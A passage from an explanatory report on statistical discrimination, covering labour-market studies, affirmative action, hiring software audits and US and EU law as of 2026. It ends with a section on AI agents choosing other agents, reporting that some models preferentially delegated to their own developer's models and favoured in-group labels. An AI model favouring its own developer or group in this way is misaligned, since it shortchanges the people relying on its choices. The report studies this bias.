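
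## Evidence from real labour markets

Economists have tested, in workplaces and on an online platform, whether people respond to how they are treated and whether a good record corrects a low opinion of them. They have also followed American firms that were subject to an affirmative-action rule for a few years and then no longer were, which is the closest real-world test of a temporary constraint.

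### How managers changed cashiers' work

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers in a French grocery chain. They followed new hires on six-month trial contracts in 34 stores, according to *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on a nearly random schedule, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under several managers. They measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair a group with favourable or unfavourable words.

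Under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers did not respond this way. This is probably because biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

The effect was large enough to hide a difference between the groups. Over all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, but on days with unbiased managers the minority cashiers did significantly better. Perhaps the stores had held minority applicants to a higher standard when hiring. A firm that looked only at the averages would see no gap and might conclude that its hiring was fair. Any screening software it trained on the same records would be based on performance that some managers had lowered.

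This is good evidence that treatment affects performance, but it covers effort from one shift to the next, not training before a hire. Someone who skipped a two-year course can't make up for it as easily as a cashier can speed up the next day under another manager. The study also doesn't establish that the managers' bias came from beliefs about productivity, or that the slower work reinforced those beliefs.

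### When a good record reverses the bias

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, tested how beliefs change as a record builds up. They posted content on a large online platform where users evaluate one another's posts, and varied the gender and past evaluations of the accounts. Women's posts received worse evaluations than men's when the accounts had no earlier evaluations, but better ones when the accounts had a run of positive evaluations.

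Correct beliefs about a difference between the groups would not easily produce this reversal. Suppose evaluators expect posts by men to average 50 points and posts by women 44. Without a record, their estimates for a man and a woman differ by 6 points. If they give the record a weight of 0.8, as in Phelps's formula, the gap between a man and a woman with the same record shrinks to 1.2 points. More evidence would shrink the gap further but never reverse it.

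A reversal in favour of women makes sense if some evaluators underrate women and others know it. A woman who has won praise from people who judge women too harshly must be very good, so her record is stronger evidence of ability than the same record from a man. Bohren and colleagues therefore concluded that biased beliefs caused the discrimination.

This correction applied to individual accounts, so a woman who joined the platform the next day with no record would presumably face the same disadvantage. A rule that gives people a first job could therefore have lasting effects on their own careers without changing employers' opinion of the next applicants. Selective feedback is also less of a problem on the platform than in hiring, because users can evaluate a post with little effort.

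### Hiding criminal records

Removing information about individuals could make employers rely more on beliefs about groups. "Ban-the-box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They are meant to help people with records, and many supporters hoped they would also help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred job applications from asking about criminal records. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43 percent more afterward. Employers who cared about records but could no longer ask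 seem to have guessed from race instead. *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (2026) cites the experiment as part of the evidence that a felony record reduces an applicant's chances of being hired.

The law hid applicants' criminal records but left their group visible, the opposite of the orchestra's screen that Phelps described. Software could create the same problem if it drops a sensitive item such as a criminal record but keeps names or addresses.

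Effects on callbacks may not carry over to employment, where the evidence is mixed. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that the laws lowered employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) examined laws that cover private employers and found no significant effect on private-sector employment for Black or Hispanic workers, with an estimated rise of 0.2 percentage points for Black workers. Agan and Starr's result is therefore stronger evidence about how employers choose whom to call than about how many people find work.

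### Firms that came under a rule and left it

The main study of lasting effects is Miller (2017), *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*. It concerns Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965 for firms with federal contracts. These firms employed about a quarter of the US workforce. A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce with the qualified workers available locally. If it employed too few minority workers in some type of job, it had to write a plan with goals and a timetable.

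The goals were not strict quotas, and firms rarely met them in the 1970s. Enforcement was also light. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts for breaking the rule, and in 2004 it reviewed about 1 percent of covered establishments.

Firms win and lose contracts all the time, so many were under the rule for only a few years. Miller used the workforce reports that larger firms file with the government, known as EEO-1 forms, from 1978 to 2004. The main sample has 36,030 establishments (individual stores, plants or offices) that Miller could observe before their first contract and after their last. About half were in retail. Miller compared them with establishments that never had a contract, using this equation:

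Black share of employees = establishment's usual level + regional trend + effect of size + θ*j*

Here θ*j* is the remaining difference *j* years after the firm's first contract, compared with the year before it. θ was flat before the first contract, whereas it would have been rising if contractors had already been hiring more Black workers for some other reason. Miller then repeated the analysis around the end of the last contract.

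| Period | Yearly change in the Black share, relative to firms that never had contracts |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 points |
| Before the last contract ended | +0.32 points |
| After the last contract ended | +0.17 points |

Five years after the first contract, the Black share was 0.88 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. In an average establishment of 170 employees, that is one or two more Black workers. Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white people in that period.

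In the five years after the last contract, the share rose by about another 0.8 points, roughly half the pace of the years just before that contract ended. Miller describes the pace as similar, which is true compared with the years after the first contract. But that earlier period already mixes years with and without the rule, because only about 35 percent of establishments still had a contract one year after their first. In a smaller sample with complete data for every year, the estimate shows no slowdown, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large one.

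The gains persisted in both samples, and Miller still found them more than a decade later. Earlier researchers had found much smaller effects. Miller argues that they underestimated the rule's effect because they counted former contractors as unaffected.

The Black share of a firm's employees can keep rising after the firm leaves the rule, even if its hiring stops improving. Suppose 14 percent of a firm's employees are Black, it replaces a tenth of its staff each year, and the rule raises the Black share of new hires to 16 percent. After five years, 14.8 percent of employees are Black. If the rule then ends but hiring stays at 16 percent, the share reaches 15.3 percent after another five years. If hiring returns to 14 percent, the share falls to 14.5 percent. A lasting one-off change in hiring would therefore produce the slower growth that Miller found. A full return to the earlier hiring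 pattern would have made the share fall, unless Black employees also started to stay longer than others.

### Better screening as an explanation

Coate and Loury's mechanism can't easily explain Miller's result, because workers look for jobs at many firms and one firm's contract hardly changes their incentive to train. The result must come from a change inside the firms.

Miller's explanation is "screening capital", meaning anything a firm pays for once that helps it judge applicants afterwards. Examples are trained personnel staff, job tests, and contacts with schools and employment agencies. In Miller's version of Phelps's model, an employer can buy a second test that is equally accurate for both groups. The weight on the test results is then

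(*p* + *k*) ÷ (*p* + *k* + *v*)

where *p* is 1 divided by the error variance of the old test, *k* is the same for the new test, and *v* is 1 divided by the variance of skill.

In the Phelps example from the start, a second test with an error variance of 25 raises the weight from 0.8 to 0.89 for group A and from 0.5 to 0.83 for group B. With the same cut-off of 62, the share of A that qualifies rises from 9 to 10 percent, and the share of B from 4.5 to 9.4 percent. If the number of jobs is fixed, some of the new hires from B replace hires from A. The new test helps B more because employers knew less about B's members to begin with.

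An employer that hires few people from group B has little reason to pay for a test that would help it judge them. A rule that requires equal hiring rates makes the test more valuable, because the employer must now hire more people from the group it finds hard to judge. Once the employer has paid for the test, it has no reason to stop using it when the rule ends.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Miller cites a 2000 study by Holzer and Neumark in which firms under the rule used more screening methods, especially formal ones such as job tests and credential checks, than similar firms did. In a 2008 study, Autor and Scarborough found that a large retailer's new job test made both minority and non-minority hires more productive without reducing minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on it.

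Miller adds a test based on employer size, since larger employers tend to screen more carefully. As establishments grew, the Black share of their employees rose, even within the same type of job. In a survey of employers in four cities, the share was higher in larger establishments if the hiring manager was white, but lower if the manager was Black. This fits the theory if managers can more easily judge applicants from their own group, because better screening then helps applicants from the other group. But the survey included fewer than 200 establishments with Black hiring managers. The pattern could also arise without better screening, because a growing firm runs out of people its manager already knows and starts to recruit from the wider population.

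### Other reasons why the gains might last

Miller's data don't fit well with the idea that former contractors kept hiring Black workers because they expected to win another contract. About 55 percent of contractors still had a contract a year later, but only about 8 percent of firms that had gone four years without one regained one the next year. By then they were no more likely to get a contract than firms that had never had one, yet the Black share of their workforce kept rising. The share also rose at much the same rate in firms that later won another contract as in those that didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a firm that failed to win a contract may still have expected to.

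The contracts may also have changed which workers firms needed. Establishments grew before their first contract and shrank around the end of their last. If size explained the Black share of employees, that share should have fallen when establishments shrank. Instead, it rose both in establishments that shrank and in those that grew, even when Miller looked only at changes within types of job.

Miller can't rule out several other mechanisms. Employers may have dropped a stereotype after working with more Black employees. New Black employees may have recommended friends, who were often Black too, or become managers and hired others. High firing costs alone can't explain the result, since they would preserve the earlier gains without adding to them. The forms count only the people working at each establishment, so Miller could not observe applicants, hires or departures.

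The effect of leaving the rule is less certain than the effect of entering it. The Black share of employees was flat before a firm's first contract, which gives a clear baseline, but it was already rising before the last contract ended, so estimates of the effect of leaving depend on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. Firms that found the rule most burdensome may also have been the ones that gave up contracts, though Miller points out that this would make lasting gains less likely to appear.

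Results were similar but less hopeful under a stronger rule, court-ordered racial hiring quotas. Miller describes earlier work with Segal on police departments subject to these quotas. When the orders ended, the Black share of employees stopped growing but did not fall.

### No gain in the 2000s

The contractor rule seems to have stopped working in later years. Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu (2023), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, applied Miller's method to more recent years. The effect was smaller in 1990–2004 than over Miller's full period and absent in 2001–2014. They also linked records of workers in 19 states to federal contracts and found no meaningful effect on the Black share of workers or new hires.

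Becoming a contractor can change a firm's hiring for reasons unrelated to the rule, so Amano-Patiño and colleagues also compared contracts just above and below $50,000, the threshold at which a written plan is required. The plan requirement made no difference either. Firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their local benchmark also did not change, so the rule's lack of effect was not simply due to firms already meeting their benchmarks. Government audits had no effect.

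The researchers blame weak compliance and note that the enforcement agency lost 28 percent of its staff between 2001 and 2010. In their 2025 revision, they describe a gap between following the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce.

These results don't refute Miller's finding about earlier decades, because we can't learn whether gains last from a rule that produced none. They do suggest that the earlier gains depended on how firms complied. A firm that builds links with new schools can keep recruiting from them after its contract ends, whereas a plan written to satisfy an auditor is of no further use.

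### Why hiring relapsed in the laboratory

The relapse in Dianat and colleagues' laboratory market is compatible with Miller's result because the laboratory firms could not buy a test or find a new source of applicants. The subsidy could have a lasting effect only by changing the firms' beliefs, and those hardly changed.

The two policies also differed in that the subsidy rewarded only the hire itself, while the contractor rule pushed firms to change how they recruited. The firms Miller studied had years to do this, and gains were more persistent at those that had been contractors for longer.

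A third difference is how much of the market the policy covered. The laboratory subsidy began and ended for every firm at once, so it also changed what workers could expect. The firms Miller studied stopped being subject to the rule one by one, while many other employers remained under it. We therefore can't infer from Miller's result whether a market would keep its gains if a rule ended everywhere on the same day.

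Another set of bans gives a reason for caution. Rosa (2026), in *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?*, studied businesses owned by minorities and women after states stopped favouring them in public contracts. These businesses gradually cut staff, with the largest cuts at Black-owned and larger businesses. They were no more likely than other businesses to close, but fewer new ones entered. The preference had brought them customers, and they lost part of their growth when it ended. The study covers public contracts rather than hiring, but the policy supplied demand directly, as the laboratory subsidy did.

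While a rule is in force, a firm that screens with software can lower the cut-off for a group, or it can improve the score by collecting better evidence about the group's applicants. If it only lowers the cut-off, it can restore the old one as soon as the rule ends, but if it has collected better evidence, it has a reason to keep using it.

### The end of the contractor rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, and its implementing regulations ended on October 26, 2026, under the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The rule ended for every contractor at once, as in the laboratory, but no published study appears to have measured the effect on employment yet. *Job pipelines for Black and Latino students 'dry up'* (Kastenbaum, 2026) reports fewer routes into work for these students after attacks on diversity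 programmes and affirmative action. But the job market was also poor, and the causes can't be separated from a news report alone.

Miller's estimates are an uncertain guide to what will happen after the 2025 order, because the firms in that study were free to keep the practices they had adopted. The 2025 order released contractors from a duty, but it also told the Department of Labor to stop allowing or encouraging them to balance their workforces by race or sex. Some firms may therefore drop practices they would otherwise have kept, so a fall in Black employment would not prove that the earlier gains had been fragile.

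Researchers may also lose the data they need to find out. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted on July 21, 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report (Morrissette 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*) and took public comments until August 24. Without those forms, nobody could repeat Miller's study in the same way for the years after the revocation.

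## Screening algorithms in use

Workforce reports show who works at a firm but not whom it turned away. Vendors of screening software have records of both but rarely share them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Earlier studies of hiring software looked at one employer at a time, so they could not follow applicants across firms.

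### Models trained on current employees

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role play the games from how random people in the pymetrics database play them. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, which 58.2 percent of applicants get on average. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications, so employers are unlikely to look at applicants who aren't recommended.

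The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of people who already have the job. Past hiring can affect it even if the model's data doesn't include race. Suppose group B makes up half of the database but only a tenth of a client's staff. Suppose 60 percent of B and 40 percent of everyone else play cautiously, and caution makes no difference to the work. Then 50 percent of the database but only 42 percent of the staff play cautiously, so playing cautiously lowers an applicant's score.

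The company tries to remove such effects from each model before clients use it, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were constrained in this way. But later applicants may differ from the people in the training data, so a model that passes the check in development can still fail it in use.

### The four-fifths test in practice

Bommasani and colleagues looked for positions that failed the four-fifths test, where a group's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the highest group's) was below 0.8. They also required the disparity to be unlikely to be due to chance, using a standard statistical test:

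z = difference between the two rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], which must be at least 1.96

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of 100 Black applicants and 55 percent of 200 white applicants. The ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.4, so the job shows adverse impact. With 30 Black and 60 white applicants and the same rates, z is 1.3. A small employer can therefore have the same disparity as a large one without failing the test.

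When researchers at pymetrics pooled all applications, every group passed. The recommendation rate was 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues object that the government's guidelines apply to each job separately. In their example, a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

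Less extreme differences can also cancel out when jobs are pooled. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, and the model for the other recommends 65 and 55 percent. The pooled rates are 52.5 and 57.5 percent, a ratio of 0.91, which passes easily, but the ratio for the first job is 0.67.

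Bommasani and colleagues tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
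| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, these counts include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6 percent) show adverse impact against Black applicants. The true number could be higher still, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race and many positions had too few who did. Adverse impact is only a reason to investigate, since an employer may be able to justify the disparity by showing that the score is related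 to the job.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

People who applied for several jobs often got the same answer each time. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten. This vendor's average failure rate was 41.8 percent. If each application had failed independently at that rate, only about 3 percent of people would have failed four times in a row, and about 1 in 6,000 would have failed ten times. Bommasani and colleagues made the comparison more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

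Applicants may get similar results from different employers partly because pymetrics stores their game results and reuses them for any job they apply to in the next 330 days. Models that weigh the same game results in similar ways produce similar results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so applying to the second employer could not change the outcome, though few applicants were in that position.

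Bommasani and colleagues compare the pymetrics data with a study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms' decisions were close to independent, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that the repeated rejections may be peculiar to centralized software. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers without a shared vendor would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data show that rejections by different employers are correlated, but not how much of the correlation is due to the shared vendor.

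Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. The researchers then simulated what would happen if people applied at random to jobs that shared applicants with the jobs they had chosen. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A shared vendor would thus mean a longer search for most people, but 84 percent of applicants in the data applied only once.

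The data do not show whether the rejected people could have done the jobs, whom the employers hired, or how the hires performed. They also include no measure of training, and the study does not follow a group's standing from one year to the next. The study therefore shows unequal treatment by software in use, but not whether anyone responded to that treatment or whether low scores caused the outcomes they predicted.

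### What a shared vendor could change

In Coate and Loury's model, a single employer gains nothing by giving a distrusted group a better chance, because workers decide whether to train based on the hiring standard they expect across the market. A vendor that screens for many employers helps set that standard. The implications below are inferred from the model, and nobody appears to have tested them in a real market.

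Take their main example again. Group B faces a standard of 0.8, half of its members train, and employers would accept unclear test results if they believed that at least 52.6 percent had trained. Suppose a vendor screens for a share v of the jobs and starts to accept B's unclear results, while other employers still refuse them. Training is then worth

0.5 + 0.25v

to a member of B, and the same share of the group trains. If the vendor covers more than about 10.5 percent of jobs, the trained share passes the dividing line. Every employer then has a reason to accept unclear results, and the vendor can drop its special treatment. Its clients lose a third of a point on each additional hire until the better-trained workers arrive, while the employers that did nothing share the benefit.

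The same influence can do harm. Suppose 75 percent of group B trains and employers treat the group well, but a vendor's faulty model rejects every member of B. If the vendor covers a share v of jobs, the value of training falls from 0.75 to 0.75(1 − v). When v is more than about 30 percent, fewer than 52.6 percent of the group train, and employers that never used the software become stricter too.

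Both effects depend on workers noticing how the software treats them and being able to respond. Few applicants know which vendor an employer uses, and they probably cannot study for a game that measures altruism. A vendor that tests programming or bookkeeping would probably influence training more than pymetrics did.

### A screener that looks for unfamiliar candidates

Software can also change what employers know. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screener that gives extra credit to candidates whose prospects are uncertain, on the same principle as Komiyama and Noda's exploration bonus. They tested it on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and only about a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

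Both of the programs they compared learned from applicants the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview from January 2018 to April 2019. After every 100 applicants, the programs added new results to their data. The standard program chose the people most likely to be hired if interviewed. The exploring program used

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

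With one trait, unfamiliarity is the candidate's distance from the average, divided by the square root of the sum of past candidates' squared distances. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had a certain degree. A new applicant with that degree gets a bonus of 27 percentage points, and one without it gets about 1. After the firm interviews 150 more people with the degree, the bonus for having it falls to 13 points. The real program applied this idea to many traits at once, including race and sex.

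Li and colleagues also tried a version without access to applicants' race, ethnicity or sex, and a standard program with a quota that made its selections reflect the mix of applicants. About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9% | 10 |
| Standard program | 4% | 32 |
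| Exploring program | 24% | 27 |
| Exploring program, blind to group | 14% | Slightly below 27 |
| Standard program with a quota | 19% | About 10 |

The standard program chose fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the recruiters did, although it kept learning from its own choices. The exploring program chose more than twice as many as the recruiters and still did much better than they did. Women made up 41 percent of the standard program's choices and 38 percent of the exploring program's, compared with 34 percent of the recruiters'.

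Most of the quota's poor result probably came from having to match the mix of applicants in every batch of 100, when the program could select only about five for interview. Li and colleagues point out that this forced it to choose about one Black or Hispanic candidate per batch, however strong or weak the batch was. A low hiring rate among those candidates can't explain most of the loss. Even if the firm had hired none of them, the other 81 percent of interviewees would have produced 26 hires per 100 interviews at the standard program's usual rate. A quota measured over a year might reduce the hiring rate much less.

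The hiring figures are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the programs chose. Li and colleagues inferred those people's chances of being hired from similar applicants who did get an interview. They checked the estimates using the firm's random assignment of résumés to strict and lenient recruiters. Among candidates interviewed only because they drew a lenient recruiter, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those the exploring program scored high and 6.3 percent of those it scored low. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough that it could be due to chance.

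"Hired" also means only that the firm made an offer and the candidate accepted, so any bias in the interviews carries over into this measure. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had job performance ratings. In the ratings they could analyse, Li and colleagues found no sign that the recruiters had been passing over likely hires to find better workers.

The bonus works like a temporary constraint with no fixed end date, since it shrinks as the firm learns. It is unclear whether its effect would last. The Black and Hispanic share did not fall over the 16 months, but neither program showed clear signs of learning in that time, partly because they could add results only for people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring program detected the change much sooner than the standard one.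 When Li and colleagues instead made a minority group's applicants weaker, the exploring program selected far fewer of them, which a quota would not have done.

The test also covers only one firm. Li and colleagues warn that a firm can hire people its rivals overlook if it alone explores, but would have to compete for them if its rivals explored too. That competition would reduce each firm's gain, though it would presumably benefit the candidates.

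### The ban on separate cut-offs

Most of the parity rules in the economic models let employers set a different standard for each group, but employers in the United States can't lawfully do this in a test. In 1991 Congress added section 703(l) to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The section has no exception for temporary measures, so Hu and Chen's rule for entry jobs would be illegal if firms applied it through test scores.

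The ban very probably covers the score from a set of games. Ranking résumés is less clearly a test, but Title VII also prohibits treating individuals differently because of race, so the distinction may not matter much. Li and colleagues' main program would be risky under either rule, because an applicant's race affects the bonus. The version that ignores group avoids this problem and still chose more Black and Hispanic candidates than the recruiters did.

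Employers used to have some room for race-conscious plans outside testing. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed certain voluntary affirmative-action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued guidelines for them the same year. The EEOC withdrew those guidelines in July 2026. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, a firm that adopts such a plan now cannot defend itself by saying it relied on the guidelines in good faith.

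A time limit would address only one legal objection to such a plan. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel criticizes the EEOC's guidelines for setting no end point, and cites Supreme Court rulings that racial preferences can't continue indefinitely. But it also argues that a preference must remedy specific past discrimination. A rule meant to change what employers across a market believe about a group would not meet that requirement, even if it were temporary.

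### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer has more freedom if it chooses one model carefully and applies it to everyone. An adverse impact claim under Title VII has three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

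For software, such an alternative may be easy to find. Training involves random choices, such as which records the program processes first, so repeating it can produce models that are about equally accurate but select the groups at different rates. The employer can train several models and keep the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, without making anyone's score depend on their group.

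There is always another model to try, however, so an employer needs to know when it has looked hard enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it ÷ value of reducing the gap by one unit

If a model costs $100 to train and the employer values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, the employer can stop training models once the expected reduction from the next one is less than 0.01 points. The employer does not know the true expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. A court could then use that limit to check that further searching was unlikely to help.

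Hays and colleagues ran tests on credit and housing data, but not on hiring data. The gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. Retraining also does not change the input data. If a model learns from records of a staff that includes few members of group B, better records may help more than a hundred new versions of the model. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had less discriminatory models available, because they could not see how it developed its models.

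There is now a dispute over how far an employer may go in choosing a model for its effect on groups. In *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while they are designing it. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter, and regards even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that retrains a model only to narrow a racial gap could be accused of such discrimination, but it would have a stronger defense if it adopted an exploring screener because it finds better candidates.

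### Enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule against adverse impact. President Trump rejected this form of liability in Executive Order 14281 in 2025, and the EEOC has ended investigations that rest on it, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. The Office would presume that tests and other selection procedures are related to the job, and would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, a standard few screening models would fail.

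The four-fifths test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The federal personnel office (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31, 2026. By October, the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's published timetable scheduled final action for November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027.

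The underlying law has not changed. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so withdrawing guidelines can't repeal the statute. Applicants can still bring their own suits against employers, and state laws still apply, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But an applicant whom a screening game doesn't recommend rarely knows how other people fared. Without a government investigation, few could collect the figures that Bommasani and colleagues obtained only with a vendor's cooperation.

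New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires some of those figures. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios and must publish a summary, but they may keep using a tool however low its ratios are. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor past data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data, as in the calculation under which pymetrics passed. Employers also have discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this discretion limited the law's effect.

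The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It requires risk management, checks of the training data for bias, record-keeping and human oversight for such systems, among other things, but it does not require equal selection rates. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for hiring software. The records would give auditors in Europe much of the information that American applicants now have to seek in court, but an employer that used them to justify separate cut-offs for different groups could still violate the EU's ban on direct discrimination.

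## Choosing among AI agents by reputation

Software agents now compete for work too, and another agent often chooses among them. A program writing a market report might pay one agent for data and another for translation. For *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected data on 66 million payments that agents made through one system, x402, over 157 days in 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. At that price, a buyer can't spend much on checking a provider, so it has to rely on records.

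### How records steer work

Ramji and colleagues rate providers from payments alone. Suppose a buyer pays a weather service, and another customer of that service also pays a mapping service. The mapping service then gets a score for the first buyer, based on how much money flows along this chain. The top-ranked provider was the one the buyer adopted next for 23.6 percent of the 813 buyers in the test, compared with 3.7 percent when providers were ranked by number of customers. The scores predict what similar buyers choose, and those providers may not do the best work.

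Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at quality more directly in *DecisionBench*. They gave 11 models long tasks and let them pass parts of the work to one another. Given only the others' names, models chose the one with the best test results for the relevant skill 14.2 percent of the time, not much better than picking at random. Models that could look up those results chose the best-scoring model 29.5 percent of the time. Better choices didn't raise the average quality of the finished work, partly because the models seldom delegated.

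Response speed and price can matter more than a seller's record. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants and contractors. Buyers took the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. No agent in this market learned from earlier purchases, so the experiment shows a bias in single decisions, not a gap that grows over time. But if buyers did keep records, nearly all of those records would be about the fastest sellers. In the repeated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), single sellers attracted most of the customers, who chose mainly on price and did too little to punish dishonesty.

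### What could count as a group

Agents might judge one another by base model (the language model an agent runs on), by developer, or by whether an agent is new. Treating these categories as groups in the economists' sense is an inference. No published study appears to measure group reputation among agents competing for tasks, meaning whether one agent's failures reduce the work that others in its group get.

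Buyers often can't see which base model an agent runs on. *LDP* (2026) notes that current protocols, such as Google's A2A, leave the model out of an agent's description, and argues for including it so that buyers can delegate better. Buyers could then also judge an agent by others that run on the same model. Such judgments might often be accurate, since these agents probably have more in common than people who share a sex or ethnic origin. But an agent's instructions and tools matter too, and *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) warns that competence at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another. A developer who builds a careful agent on a distrusted model is in much the same position as a trained worker in Coate and Loury's group B.

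There is some evidence that the developer's name affects which agent a model chooses. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 passed work to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though in only 52 delegations. DeepSeek's models and one of Google's also favoured their own developer, by factors of about 1.5 to 1.9. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and another Google model chose its own developer less often than chance would predict. These are preferences for a name, and the test does not show that past results produced them.

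*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) is more relevant to reputation because it separates the effect of a group label from that of shared history. A label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. When favouring someone required a sacrifice, history added about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models. However, the agents were making allocation decisions rather than hiring decisions.

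### Who invests, and what lost work does

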